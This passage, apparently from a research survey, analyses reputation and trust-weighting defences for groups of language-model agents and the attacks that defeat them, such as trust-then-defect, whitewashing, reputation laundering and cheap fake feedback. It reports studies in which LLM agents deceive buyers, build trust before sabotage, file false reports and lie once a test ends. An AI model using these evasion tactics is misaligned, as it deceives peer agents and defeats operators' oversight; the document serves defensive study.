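| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The collapse of CP-WBFT is expected under its rules when a neighbor claims a confidence of 1.0. It also shows that a stronger model does not help if the protocol tells it to adopt the answer of whoever sounds most certain. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, however, both methods changed average accuracy by no more than a percentage point.

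SAC clearly did better, but for HMMT-25 the table doesn't compare it with a plain majority vote taken before the agents exchanged messages. That vote would have been right on every problem, by four votes to three, because all four honest agents started with the right answer. Under SAC, the majority was right on 93% of the problems, so the exchange slightly lowered accuracy. SAC is more useful when some honest agents can learn from others, as on MATH-500, where it raised the weak agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% in the fully connected network.

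The number of rounds also affects the results. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the strong agents in the fully connected network started at 79%. They dropped to about 70% after rounds one, three and five, and recovered to 77–79% after rounds two, four and six. The GPT-5 agents followed a similar pattern on the commonsense questions. The published results come from round six. SAC would have shown a loss of 11 points on RTE if the test had stopped one round earlier.

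The main limitation is that the attacker's stored answers came from unrelated questions. SAC ignores the attacker's stated confidence, and a model that has just solved the ticket problem can easily reject an answer to a different problem. The tests therefore show that receivers can filter out irrelevant messages, but not what happens when G sends a plausible argument for 456. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this behavior, in networks of seven and nine agents.

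*Persuasion from Within* reports tests with a more capable opponent, a model trained to persuade, which joined three honest agents in debates on 400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The honest agents were right 69% of the time without an attack and 25% with one. A version of CP-WBFT raised their accuracy under attack to 32%, SAC to 37% and an adaptation of W-MSR to 46%, so each defense recovered less than half of the loss.

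The same researchers tested both defenses in a game where agents had to agree on a number. Without an attacker, the agreement rate was 46% with no defense, 25% with SAC, and 72% with CP-WBFT. The CP-WBFT result suggests that following the most confident agent helps honest agents coordinate. With the trained attacker in the group, the rate fell to 14% with either defense or none.

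## Reputation computed from a track record

Under SAC, a receiver scores each message without considering the sender's earlier answers. A reputation system instead computes a trust weight, called reputation, from an agent's past behavior, so an agent can't raise its reputation by writing a higher number next to its answer.

Reputation estimates what an agent will do from what it has done before. It differs from confidence, which concerns a single answer, and from capability, which is what the agent could do if it tried. G may run on a strong model that can easily solve the ticket problem and may state a confidence of 1.0, but its reputation depends on how often it has answered correctly.

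Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the protocols agents use to find and call each other describe which skills an agent offers, but not how often it performs them correctly. An agent that overstates its abilities can therefore publish the same advertisement as a reliable one.

### Counting successes and failures

The Beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, needs only two counts for each agent. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, uses it to weight agents' votes on what to admit to a shared knowledge base. Every agent starts with α = 1 and β = 1. A good outcome adds 1 to α, and a bad outcome adds 1 to β. The agent's reputation is

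r = α / (α + β).

A new agent has a reputation of 0.5. After nine right answers out of ten, its reputation is 10/12, or 0.83, and after 90 out of 100 it is 91/102, or 0.89. The two starting counts keep a short record from producing an extreme score. An agent with ten right answers out of ten gets 11/12, which gives it a log-odds weight of 2.4 instead of an infinite one.

Johnson also discounts old evidence. While an agent is inactive, both counts shrink by the same percentage each round, so its reputation stays the same but rests on less evidence. With a decay of 1% per round, the agent with 90 right answers out of 100 still has a reputation of 0.89 after 100 idle rounds. A single mistake then lowers it by 0.023, compared with 0.009 before the idle period.

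Beta reputation gives the same weight to feedback from every source. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina developed in 2003 for peer-to-peer networks, gives more weight to feedback from agents that others trust. Each agent i divides one unit of trust among the agents it has had good experiences with, and C(i,j) is the share that goes to agent j. The global trust of agent j is then

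t(j) = (1 − ε) × Σ C(i,j) t(i) + ε p(j),

where the sum runs over all agents i. The values p(j) favor agents that the operator already trusts, and ε sets how much this prior trust counts. Software finds the solution by applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

Suppose A, B and C each split their trust equally between the other two, while G and a second hostile agent, H, vouch only for each other. The operator's prior trust is all on A, and ε is 0.1. G and H then receive no trust, however highly they rate each other. But if A mistakenly gives a tenth of its trust to G, the pair ends up with 27% of all trust, because trust that reaches G and H circulates between them and only a fraction ε of it leaves at each step.

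### Credibility scores

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, apply reputation to groups of language models. Every agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5. After each question, the system gives the group's answer a reward between −1 and 1 and works out how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

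new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where the learning rate η sets how fast scores change. On the next question, a coordinator model reads the scores together with the agents' answers and writes the group's answer. If the agents don't communicate, a program can instead pick the answer closest in meaning to the weighted average of all answers.

The contribution can be a Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Suppose A and B give the right answer, 476, G answers 456, and the group takes a majority vote. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or an empty group. A raises the reward by 1 in every order except the one where it joins second, right after B, when it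 changes nothing. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of 5/6, and G has −2/3. With η = 0.1 and a reward of 1, A's score rises from 0.5 to 0.542 and G's falls from 0.5 to 0.467.

As written, the formula fails when the group is wrong. If G and an accomplice outvote A, G's Shapley value and the reward are both negative. Their product is positive, so G's score rises while A's falls. The published scores of hostile agents did fall, so the software may handle this case differently.

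Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible subgroups doubles with every added agent. If the agents talk to each other, each subgroup would need its own discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore had a judge model, GPT-4o mini, read the discussion and divide the credit or blame among the agents.

In one of the paper's examples, the group gave a wrong answer, and the judge attributed 40% of that answer to an agent with a score of 0.4034. With η = 0.1, the formula gives a new score of 0.387, but the published score is 0.3951. The published numbers fit if the software first subtracts the average contribution, which is 0.2 in a group of five. With that subtraction, agents that contributed less than average to a wrong answer gain credibility, as two agents did in this example.

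The example also raises doubts about the judge. The two agents that lost credibility had started with the right answer, while an agent that gave the group's wrong answer throughout kept its score.

### Tests with three hostile agents among five

In the main tests, three of the five agents had instructions to secretly introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a coordinator that saw the credibility scores with one that did not.

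On school math problems, the credibility scores raised Qwen's accuracy from 65% to 75.5% when random pairs of agents exchanged messages. They raised Llama's from 23% to 43% when the agents formed a chain in order of credibility. Most gains across the four tasks were between 5 and 26 points, but Mistral lost 7 points on research questions in the chain. When Llama agents answered without any discussion, weighting by credibility added only 2 to 6 points.

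A plain majority vote beat credibility scoring on the school math problems and came second on multiple-choice questions, which is surprising because three of the five agents were hostile. Some hostile agents gave the right answer, either to hide their role or because the honest agents had persuaded them, so the attack was weaker than the number of hostile agents suggests.

None of these tests included an attacker that first built up trust. The hostile agents had instructions to mislead from the first question, which is the easiest behavior for a reputation system to detect. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to deceive might escape detection.

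### Trust weights from questions with known answers

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, compute trust from questions whose answers the operator already knows. They start from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists use to describe how people influence each other's opinions. In this model, an agent's next opinion is a mix of its first opinion, its current one and the weighted average of its neighbors' opinions. It closely fitted the opinions that their language models reported over ten rounds, with R² between 0.85 and 0.98.

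Their formulas show why trust weights matter. Suppose six agents all hear each other and one of them never changes its mind. Each honest agent's final opinion is 20% its own first opinion and 80% the trust-weighted average of the group's opinions. If the honest agents give the stubborn one a fifth of their trust, its view accounts for 54% of the group's average opinion. If they give it a twentieth, the share falls to 31%, and more than half of that comes from the stubborn agent's own opinion being one of the six averaged.

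Abedini and colleagues tested three ways of setting the weights:

1. In the warm-up scheme, every agent first answers ten questions with known answers. Its trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The weights then stay frozen.
2. In the sparse scheme, every agent starts at 0.5. The operator checks a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the weights after each check.
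3. The combined scheme starts with the warm-up and then adds the random checks.

The operator looks only at each agent's first answer, before any peer has influenced it. Squaring the accuracy widens the gap between good and bad agents. An agent that is right 90% of the time has 1.8 times the accuracy of one that is right half the time, but 3.2 times the weight. Ten questions are a small sample, so an honest agent with a true accuracy of 80% has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right, which would leave it with a weight of at most 0.36.

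The software prints the sender's weight beside each message and prompts the receiving agent to add up the trust behind each answer and choose the one with the highest total. The software doesn't enforce the weights, so the defense depends on how well the receiving model follows the prompt.

The attacker in these tests was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The table shows its success rate, which is the percentage of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It includes only questions that all honest agents got right without an attacker.

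| Defense | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Combined, against an attacker that first earned trust | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up worked best against the simple attacker and helped all five models. This was to be expected, because an agent that is wrong on every warm-up question gets a weight of zero. The sparse scheme takes longer to identify the attacker because all agents start with the same weight, and it made the attack more successful with MiniMax-M2.5.

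Abedini and colleagues tested the combined scheme only against an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied afterward. For three of the five models, this attacker did more damage despite the scheme than the simple attacker did when there was no defense.

### Where the feedback comes from

Checking an agent's past work against known answers is the most reliable way to judge it, but somebody has to supply the answers. Mittal suggests that callers send an agent a test task with a known answer before trusting it with a real one, and notes that good tests take a lot of work to design. The tests must also look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognizes them can behave well only when it is being scored.

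Using a judge model takes less computation, but its mistakes enter every agent's record. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on school math dropped by 54%. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a group of five. Even GPT-4o mini often accepted programs that did not work. On a sample of 50 programming tasks, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the group with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%. A better judge might fix this, but the researchers concede that it might then make more sense to have the judge do the task itself.

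Agreeing with peers takes an agent almost no effort. In Johnson's simulations, an agent's reputation rises when it votes with the weighted majority and falls when it votes against it. Johnson argues that honest agents will gain weight over time because their votes usually match the outcome, but this is true only if honest agents already hold most of the weight. Johnson concedes that the argument is circular and presents it as a claim about stability. A group with an honest weighted majority tends to keep it, but a group without one may never gain it.

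A group that takes its own answers as correct when it updates reputations can entrench a wrong majority, as in the earlier example with halved weights, and the error can outlast that majority. Suppose the seven agents answer ten discount problems, and D misreads the discount just as E and F do. Together with G, they win every vote, so these four agents each end up with a Beta reputation of 11/12, and A, B and C each end up with 1/12. D then switches to the right answer on the next problem. An equal vote would now favor the right answer by four to three, but the weighted vote gives it 1.17 against 2.75 for the wrong one. The group is still wrong, and D loses reputation because its answer differs from the group's.

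Reputation weighting nevertheless did better than equal weighting in the simulations. The agents were 100 simple programs, not language models, with seven types of behavior. When 40% of the agents were honest, 82.6% of the entries the group accepted were good with reputation weighting, compared with 79.4% with equal weighting. When 25% were honest, the figures were 80.7% and 73.8%. Although honest agents were a minority, the others probably did not act as a single bloc, because they included careless, faulty and sycophantic agents as well as malicious ones.

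Two features of the simulation also weakened the circularity. If the group later retracted an entry, everyone who had approved it lost reputation, so old votes could be judged a second time. Agents also could not see each other's votes before the vote closed. Hiding the votes mattered even more than reputation did. Without it, the share of good entries fell to 74.4% and 72.1%.

Johnson also replayed human ratings from Community Notes, the system through which X users add context to posts, and measured how often each method reached the same verdict as Community Notes. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the reputation-weighted protocol matched 99.5% of verdicts, while a plain majority matched 98.0%. On notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol matched 95.0% and the majority matched 98.2%. Weighting seems to help most when there are few votes, as is usual in a group of language-model agents,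 though human ratings don't show how such agents behave.

### Easy tasks and replaced models

A reputation can be misleading even when the verdicts behind it are correct. Suppose E has answered 50 problems without discounts and got them all right, while A has answered 50 discount problems and got 40 right. Their Beta reputations are 0.98 and 0.79. On the concert ticket problem, the group would give E more weight, although A is much better at discount problems.

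The way a system computes reputation can affect how much agents gain from easy tasks. Under the printed credibility formula, five agents that share the credit equally all double their scores after about 35 right answers. If the software subtracts the average contribution, their scores stay the same, so agents gain no reputation from questions that everyone can answer.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to strictly checked work. In a hypothetical example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate as judged by expert reviewers. A new audit would probably go to the first agent if each had a single score, but would go to the second if each had separate records.

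They have not tested this framework, and dividing an agent's record into categories makes each estimate less certain. An agent with 60 checked answers across six categories averages only ten in each. Tasks of the same type can also differ in difficulty, so an agent that can choose its tasks could still collect the easy ones.

Anyone who relies on reputation also assumes the agent stays the same. Mittal observes that a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing how the agent is advertised. Suppose an agent has been right on 90 of 100 questions, and its owner switches to a cheaper model that is right 60% of the time. After 20 more questions, its Beta reputation is still about 0.84. It takes almost 200 questions after the switch to fall to 0.70, or about 110 if the counts fade by 1% per question.

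Mittal proposes treating a change of version as a reason to discard the old evidence and test the agent again. This works if the provider announces the change, and regular tests can reveal an unannounced one. If an agent must answer at least 15 of 20 test questions correctly, the old model would fail about 1% of the time and the new one 87% of the time. However, an agent with a bad record could announce a new version to get rid of it, so new versions should start with little weight.

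### What a public registry records

In the systems discussed so far, one operator keeps the records. Agents that belong to different companies may not have a common operator, and ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible networks, is meant to provide a public record for them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines its use on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. By then, the record held about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

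The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores feedback. Each entry has a number, up to two free-text tags describing what the number measures, and optionally a link to a file with more detail, which can include proof of payment. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, which would be the strongest evidence of the three. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the main networks, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers only identity and reputation.

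Users of the registry compute reputations themselves by choosing which reviewers and tags to include and calling a built-in function that returns the mean of those reviewers' numbers. The designers warn against including all reviewers and expect others to build services that rate the reviewers, but no such service existed in May 2026.

Many of the agents were not usable, since only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The feedback was also hard to compare, and its mean has no clear meaning, because the standard sets no scale. Some reviewers gave ratings out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same tag, and several hundred entries on Base recorded revenue.

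Anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operators can submit feedback on it, even without having used it. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single entry of about −155,000 would lower the mean score of the agent with the most feedback, which had 1,552 entries, from 99.9 to 0. Manipulating a score cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks.

A median would resist a single extreme entry, but entries are so cheap that an attacker could buy a majority. At 5.5 cents each, 1,553 false entries would cost about $85. Attempts at manipulation already appear common. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as probable false identities acting together. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no valid feedback.

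## Trust-then-defect attacks

In a trust-then-defect attack, an agent earns a good reputation by answering correctly for a while, then uses its influence to push a wrong answer. Stricter checks on feedback don't prevent the attack, because the feedback that built the agent's reputation is true.

Zhang and colleagues use a threat model in which malicious agents may behave honestly to build up reputation and start attacking whenever they choose. They class such attacks as "self-promoting", a category from Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's 2009 survey of attacks on reputation systems.

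### Five forms

Most of the names for these attacks come from research on online markets and networks of devices. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) defines on-off attacks and whitewashing. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) describes value imbalance.

| Form | What the agent does | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
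| Single exit | Answers correctly up to a chosen moment and lies from then on | The agent no longer needs its reputation |
| On-off | Switches back and forth between right and wrong answers | The right answers make up for the wrong ones |
| Value imbalance | Is honest on small tasks and lies on a large one | The score counts tasks, whatever they are worth |
| Reputation lag | Lies during the delay before new ratings appear | Other agents still see the old score |
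| Whitewashing | Drops a name with a bad record and returns under a new one | The new name has no bad record |

Terminology varies. Zhang and colleagues use "on-off" for agents that attack on every task once they have built up reputation, which corresponds to "single exit" in the table. They also test a version with several colluding agents, in which only some lie during an attack, so the others keep their good records.

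### What twenty right answers buy

Beta reputation starts from a uniform prior, which means that every level of reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in. After G has answered 20 questions correctly, its reputation is 21/22, or about 0.95. If it then lies k times in a row, its reputation is

r = 21 / (22 + k).

If an agent gives 20 right answers and then starts lying, its trust score reaches exactly 0.5 after 20 lies and falls below it on the 21st. The formula uses only the totals, so the same 41 answers in random order would produce the same score, although a run of right answers followed by a run of wrong ones is a much clearer warning.

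How much damage G can do in the meantime depends on how the group uses the score:

- If the group accepts work from any agent with a reputation of at least 0.5, it accepts all 21 wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts five.
- If the group gives each question to the agent with the highest reputation, G competes with the honest agents. Suppose the best of them has been right on 14 of 20 questions and has a reputation of 0.68. G stays ahead until its ninth lie, so the group gets nine wrong answers.
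- If the group votes with log-odds weights, a single attacker may be too weak. But suppose three agents in a group of ten have perfect records on 20 questions and the other seven have each been right on 14. The three hold a total weight of 9.1 against 5.3. If they defect together, they win the first two votes and lose the third, even if all seven honest agents are right every time and the group learns the correct answer after each vote.

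An attacker with a longer record can give more wrong answers before losing trust. After 100 right answers, G would need 101 failures to fall below 0.5, and a group with a threshold of 0.8 would accept 25 wrong answers instead of five. Long records make the estimate more reliable for agents that behave consistently, but slower to respond when an agent's behavior changes.

### Lying only when it pays

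An on-off attacker can keep a high reputation while it attacks. If G lies on every sixth question, its reputation settles at about 0.83, and once it has answered 18 questions it never drops below 0.8. An honest agent that is right 83% of the time has the same score, but unlike that agent, G can choose which questions it gets wrong and save its lies for the important ones. Buhnova also describes an "opportunistic service" attack, in which an agent whose reputation has fallen too low offers good service to repair it.

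An agent can also exploit value imbalance by earning trust on small transactions and then lying about a large one. Suppose G gives right answers on 20 purchases of $1 each and then lies about one of $500. Its reputation is still 21/23, or 0.91. Gaur and Sharma propose changing reputations in proportion to the value of the transaction. If every dollar counted as one outcome, the lie would lower G's reputation to 0.04. But the penalty comes only after the group has lost the $500, so it deters only an agent that still needs its reputation.

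The harm an agent can do during the reputation lag depends on how fast it works. If ratings take five rounds to appear, G can lie for five rounds before anyone sees the first bad rating. A human seller might complete a few sales in that time, but a language-model agent that answers 20 questions per round could give 100 wrong answers.

### Returning under a new name

After 20 right answers and 21 wrong ones, G would need 67 more right answers in a row to bring its reputation back to 0.8, but only three if it rejoined under a new name. It would use only one name at a time, so a rule against multiple votes would not stop it.

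The obvious remedy for re-entry is to start newcomers with the minimum reputation. Gaur and Sharma point out that systems in which new sellers start above the minimum suffer heavily from re-entry. In their own design, new sellers start at zero, and once the market has been running for a while, buyers choose a new seller only with a small probability. If a newcomer cheats before its reputation passes a certain threshold, the buyer never deals with it again.

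Giving newcomers little trust removes the advantage of taking a new name, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick analyzed this problem in a 2001 paper on "cheap pseudonyms". The problem matters for groups of language-model agents because a new agent may run on a much better model than the agents the group already trusts do.

### Why a known last round matters

Reputation encourages honesty by making future business depend on present behavior. If an agent knows which round is the last, it has no future business to protect in that round.

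*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online market in which a seller has $18 to spend each round. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. Buyers discover the true quality only after paying. An honest seller can make four high-quality products for a profit of $16. A dishonest seller can make nine low-quality products and advertise them as high-quality, for a profit of $54.

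Suppose everyone knows that the market closes after round ten. In round ten, a seller that cares only about profit will cheat. Buyers who expect this will ignore its reputation in that round, so the seller has no reason to protect that reputation in round nine. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round and predicts cheating from the start.

The argument assumes that buyers know what kind of seller they face. If buyers think the seller might be honest by nature, a dishonest seller can gain by behaving well until shortly before the end. This is the single-exit form of the attack. Lei and colleagues cite a similar pattern among people. A 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu found that negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

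Honesty can pay if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose the market continues after each round with probability δ. Let H be the profit from an honest round, D the profit from a dishonest one, and P the profit per round after buyers have caught the seller. A seller that stays honest expects H/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats now expects D + δP/(1 − δ). Staying honest is at least as good if

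δ ≥ (D − H) / (D − P).

If H = 16, D = 54, and P = 0 because buyers avoid a known cheat, δ must be at least 0.70. If the seller can still sell nine low-quality products honestly, P is 9 and δ must be at least 0.84. If delayed ratings let the seller cheat for three rounds before buyers find out, and it earns nothing afterward, δ must be at least 0.89. If the seller can return at once under a new name that buyers trust just as much, cheating is more profitable than honesty however long the market lasts.

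This reply works for agents that want to keep earning from future rounds, but it doesn't help much against an attacker with an outside motive. If one wrong answer were worth $10,000 to G's owner, δ would have to be above 0.998 for honesty at $16 per round to be more profitable.

Designers can also create a last round by accident. Abedini and colleagues' warm-up scheme freezes agents' weights after a test, so an agent that detects the end of the test can then lie without losing weight. Adding random checks means that later lies could still lower its weight.

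### The simulated market

Lei and colleagues tested whether language models behave like the sellers in this argument. They set up a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, an older model. The market ran for ten rounds, and they repeated the experiment five times. In the version discussed here, ratings were buyers' only protection.

The model chose to deceive without being told to, but the sellers' instructions suggested it. They named profit as the sole objective, stated that sellers could advertise any quality, and included an example of the profit from selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one. They also offered an action that would "refresh" a seller's reputation.

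The researchers measured intent by interviewing every seller in every round, and they kept the interviews out of the sellers' memory. Each question offered a choice between an exploitative answer and an honest one.

| Form | Situation in the question | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Imagine that this is the final round and that your reputation will then be deleted | 100% |
| Re-entry | Past fraud has earned you many bad reviews, and you can reset your identity | 63.4% |
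| Initial window | The market has just opened and buyers can't see your history | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | You could cut prices to build a high reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Delayed feedback can hide quality problems for a while | 16.2% |

The 100% figure shows that GPT-4o recognized the logic of a last round in a hypothetical case, not that every seller had been planning an exit. The re-entry question was also hypothetical, since sellers had to imagine that they had already committed fraud. The value-imbalance question is the weakest of the five, because it was only about cutting prices, which sellers in this market couldn't do, and not about cheating on a large sale. The low figure for reputation lag is more informative, because the honest answer included a reference to future penalties, and most sellers chose it.

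The sellers' actions were more moderate than their answers about the last round. They listed an average of 132 falsely advertised products per run, or 26% of the total, and reset their reputations 10.6 times per run. In a second set of runs with ratings alone, only 46 of 357 products, or 13%, were falsely advertised. In these runs, the average number of genuine high-quality products on offer was at least 13 in every round, including the last. Since each seller could afford four, at least three of the ten must still have been making some in the last round. However, the sellers' written reasoning about false listings involved deception more often in rounds eight to ten, which is some sign of an end effect.

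Ratings also had no effect on sales, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer. Cheating in every round was the most profitable strategy, but GPT-4o cheated far less often, possibly because the instructions said a higher rating might attract more buyers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a reputation system deters cheating when bad ratings reduce sales.

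Lei and colleagues also tested a deposit. A seller could put up $8 to back its claim of high quality, and a deceived buyer could collect that money for a $1 fee. A seller caught cheating then lost $2 per product instead of earning $6. False listings fell from 46 to 14 per run. A deposit works even in the last round because the seller loses the money immediately, but someone must establish the true quality after the sale.

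### Building trust inside a game

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) observed a clearer case of trust-building in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions, and two evil players secretly try to make the missions fail. A leader proposes a team for each mission and the players vote on it. An evil player on the team can sabotage the mission at once, or let it succeed to gain the others' trust for a later mission.

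All players ran on GPT-5.1. With a medium or high reasoning budget, evil players let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games. With a low budget, they did so in none of the six games in the same experiment but in 27 of 76 other games, a difference that could be due to chance. The samples are small, but the results suggest that models use this strategy more often when they reason for longer. Because the game assigned the evil role, the results concern how a model carries out a hostile task, not whether it would take one up by itself.

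The players also remembered earlier games. Over 30 games, leaders and voters put the two players with the best reputations on 46% more approved teams than the two with the worst, though with only two players in each group, the difference may also have had another cause. Reputation was a poor guide because the game assigned roles at random each time, so a player that was good in one game could easily be evil in the next. Some players noticed this problem, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

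In most experiments on groups of agents that answer questions, researchers have scripted the attack. Zhang and colleagues gave ten agents programming tasks and had three of them build a reputation before attacking. In eight such tests, the group still solved 78% to 82% of the tasks when using the best of seven existing aggregation rules. The agents didn't debate, so the attackers could use their reputation to influence the final decision but not to persuade the others. Zhang and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues (2026) on financial discussions, where agents can gain their peers' trust and later inject fabricated information.

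### Sound agents that change

A record of 20 right answers followed by five wrong ones doesn't show why the agent changed. Its owner may have planned the attack from the start. An outsider may have taken over a sound agent, for example through instructions hidden in a document it read. Or the owner may have installed a faulty update. The agent's beta reputation is 21/27, or 0.78, in all three cases.

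Whatever the cause, the group can start by not relying on the agent until someone finds out what happened. What should happen to the agent's record depends on the cause. If the attack was planned, the 20 right answers were part of it, and the agent should not get credit for them. If an outsider took over the agent, those answers are still good evidence about the original version, so the operator can restore that version, fix the weakness and return most of its reputation. After a faulty update, the operator can go back to the old version and its record, while the new version has to earn its own, as Mittal proposes for any change of model.

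These cases can overlap. Buhnova discusses software updates for self-driving vehicles, which may contain faults deliberately hidden by an insider at the software company. She recommends that a vehicle build up trust in an update gradually, for instance by simulating its behavior, before letting it control critical driving functions. If a sabotaged update later causes crashes, the vehicle was sound and the attacker was further up the supply chain. Restoring the old software repairs the vehicle, but the supplier's other updates also need checking.

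The pattern of errors may help identify the cause. An agent that starts failing on all kinds of questions right after an update probably has a faulty update. One that still passes every test question and fails only when a lot of money is at stake is more likely to be under hostile control, though the pattern doesn't show whether its owner or an intruder is responsible. An owner that planned the attack can also claim its agent was hacked. If that claim were enough to restore the agent's old reputation, the owner could escape the consequences as easily as by registering the agent under a new name. The operator therefore needs evidence that the owner can't fabricate, such as activity logs kept by another party.

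## Scores that react to defection

Plain Beta reputation falls slowly when a trusted agent turns hostile. After 20 right answers, G's score drops below 0.5 only on its 21st lie. The three main remedies are to discount old evidence, to count failures more heavily than successes, and to check the current answer regardless of the agent's record. The first two lower the score sooner, but only checking the current answer can stop the first lie.

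### Forgetting and heavier penalties

The software can discount old evidence by multiplying both counts, α and β, by 0.9 before it adds each new result. After 20 right answers, G's α is 8.9 instead of 21, and six lies lower its score to 0.499. Alternatively, the software can keep all the evidence but add 5 to β for each failure. G's score after k lies is then 21/(22 + 5k), which is exactly 0.5 after four lies and 0.45 after five.

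| Rule | Failures needed to fall below 0.5 after 20 right answers | After 100 right answers | Long-run score of an agent that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Beta reputation | 21 | 101 | 0.80 |
| Evidence shrinks to 90% each round | 6 | 7 | about 0.80 |
| Each failure counts five times | 5 | 21 | 0.44 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | about 0.44 |

Forgetting limits how much trust an agent can build up. With a factor of 0.9, the evidence never weighs more than ten answers, so a record of 100 right answers protects G only slightly more than a record of 20. A heavier penalty alone doesn't set such a limit, so an agent with a longer record can still tell more lies before it loses trust.

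Forgetting makes the score noisier because it depends on fewer answers. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time will typically have a score between 0.71 and 0.89, depending on its recent luck. Forgetting also helps an on-off attacker recover. Once G has fallen just below 0.5, it needs only nine right answers in a row to climb back to 0.8, compared with 67 under the plain rule.

The heavier penalty makes honest agents look bad. Out of 100 answers, an agent that is right 80% of the time adds 80 to α and 5 × 20 = 100 to β, so its score settles near 80/180, or 0.44. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, prove the general result. If an agent is right with probability ρ and each failure counts ω times, its score settles at

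ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)),

however fast the system forgets. With ω = 5, the result is above 0.5 whenever the agent errs less than one time in six. An attacker that lies on every seventh question settles at 0.55, so the group trusts it more than the honest agent at 0.44.

If the group only compares scores with a threshold, the fivefold penalty has nearly the same effect as a higher threshold. With the penalty, an agent with v right answers and f wrong ones scores at least 0.5 exactly when v ≥ 5f. Under the plain rule, it scores at least 5/6 exactly when v ≥ 5f + 4, which is almost the same condition.

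The penalty makes more difference when the score is a voting weight, and not always for the better. In the earlier group of ten, three agents are right 90% of the time and seven are right 70% of the time. If weights equal accuracy, the three hold 36% of the total. Under the fivefold penalty, their scores settle at 0.64 and the others' at 0.32, so their share rises to 46%. If the three start lying, they lose this influence quickly, but they have more of it on the first vote they attack than they would if weights equaled accuracy.

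### Laundering a reputation

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied penalties of this kind in simulated markets where agents can report each other for breaking the rules. The agents compete for attention on a social network, users of a chatbot service, or fish in a shared lake. Half of the agents are bad, either because of hostile instructions or because the researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated bad advice and insecure code.

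At first, the system removed any agent that was reported. On the social network and in the chatbot market, the fine-tuned bad agents responded by filing false reports against competitors, without being told to. The system then removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

Their first reputation-based remedy, RepVote, gives every agent a score for how reliable its reports are. The score starts at 2/3 (α = 2, β = 1). When an agent reports another, the software adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion level. When that level reaches 2/3, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters checks the target's recent actions, and the software removes the target if the model finds a clear violation. The software then updates the scores of everyone who reported that target. An agent that files many false reports soon has too little influence to trigger a check by itself.

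RepVote is vulnerable to what Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering, in which an agent mixes true reports with false ones to keep its score up. The agent can keep its initial score as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false. If each false report counts three times, the limit drops to one in seven. With that weighting, the score of an agent that lies in half its reports levels off at 0.25, however long it continues.

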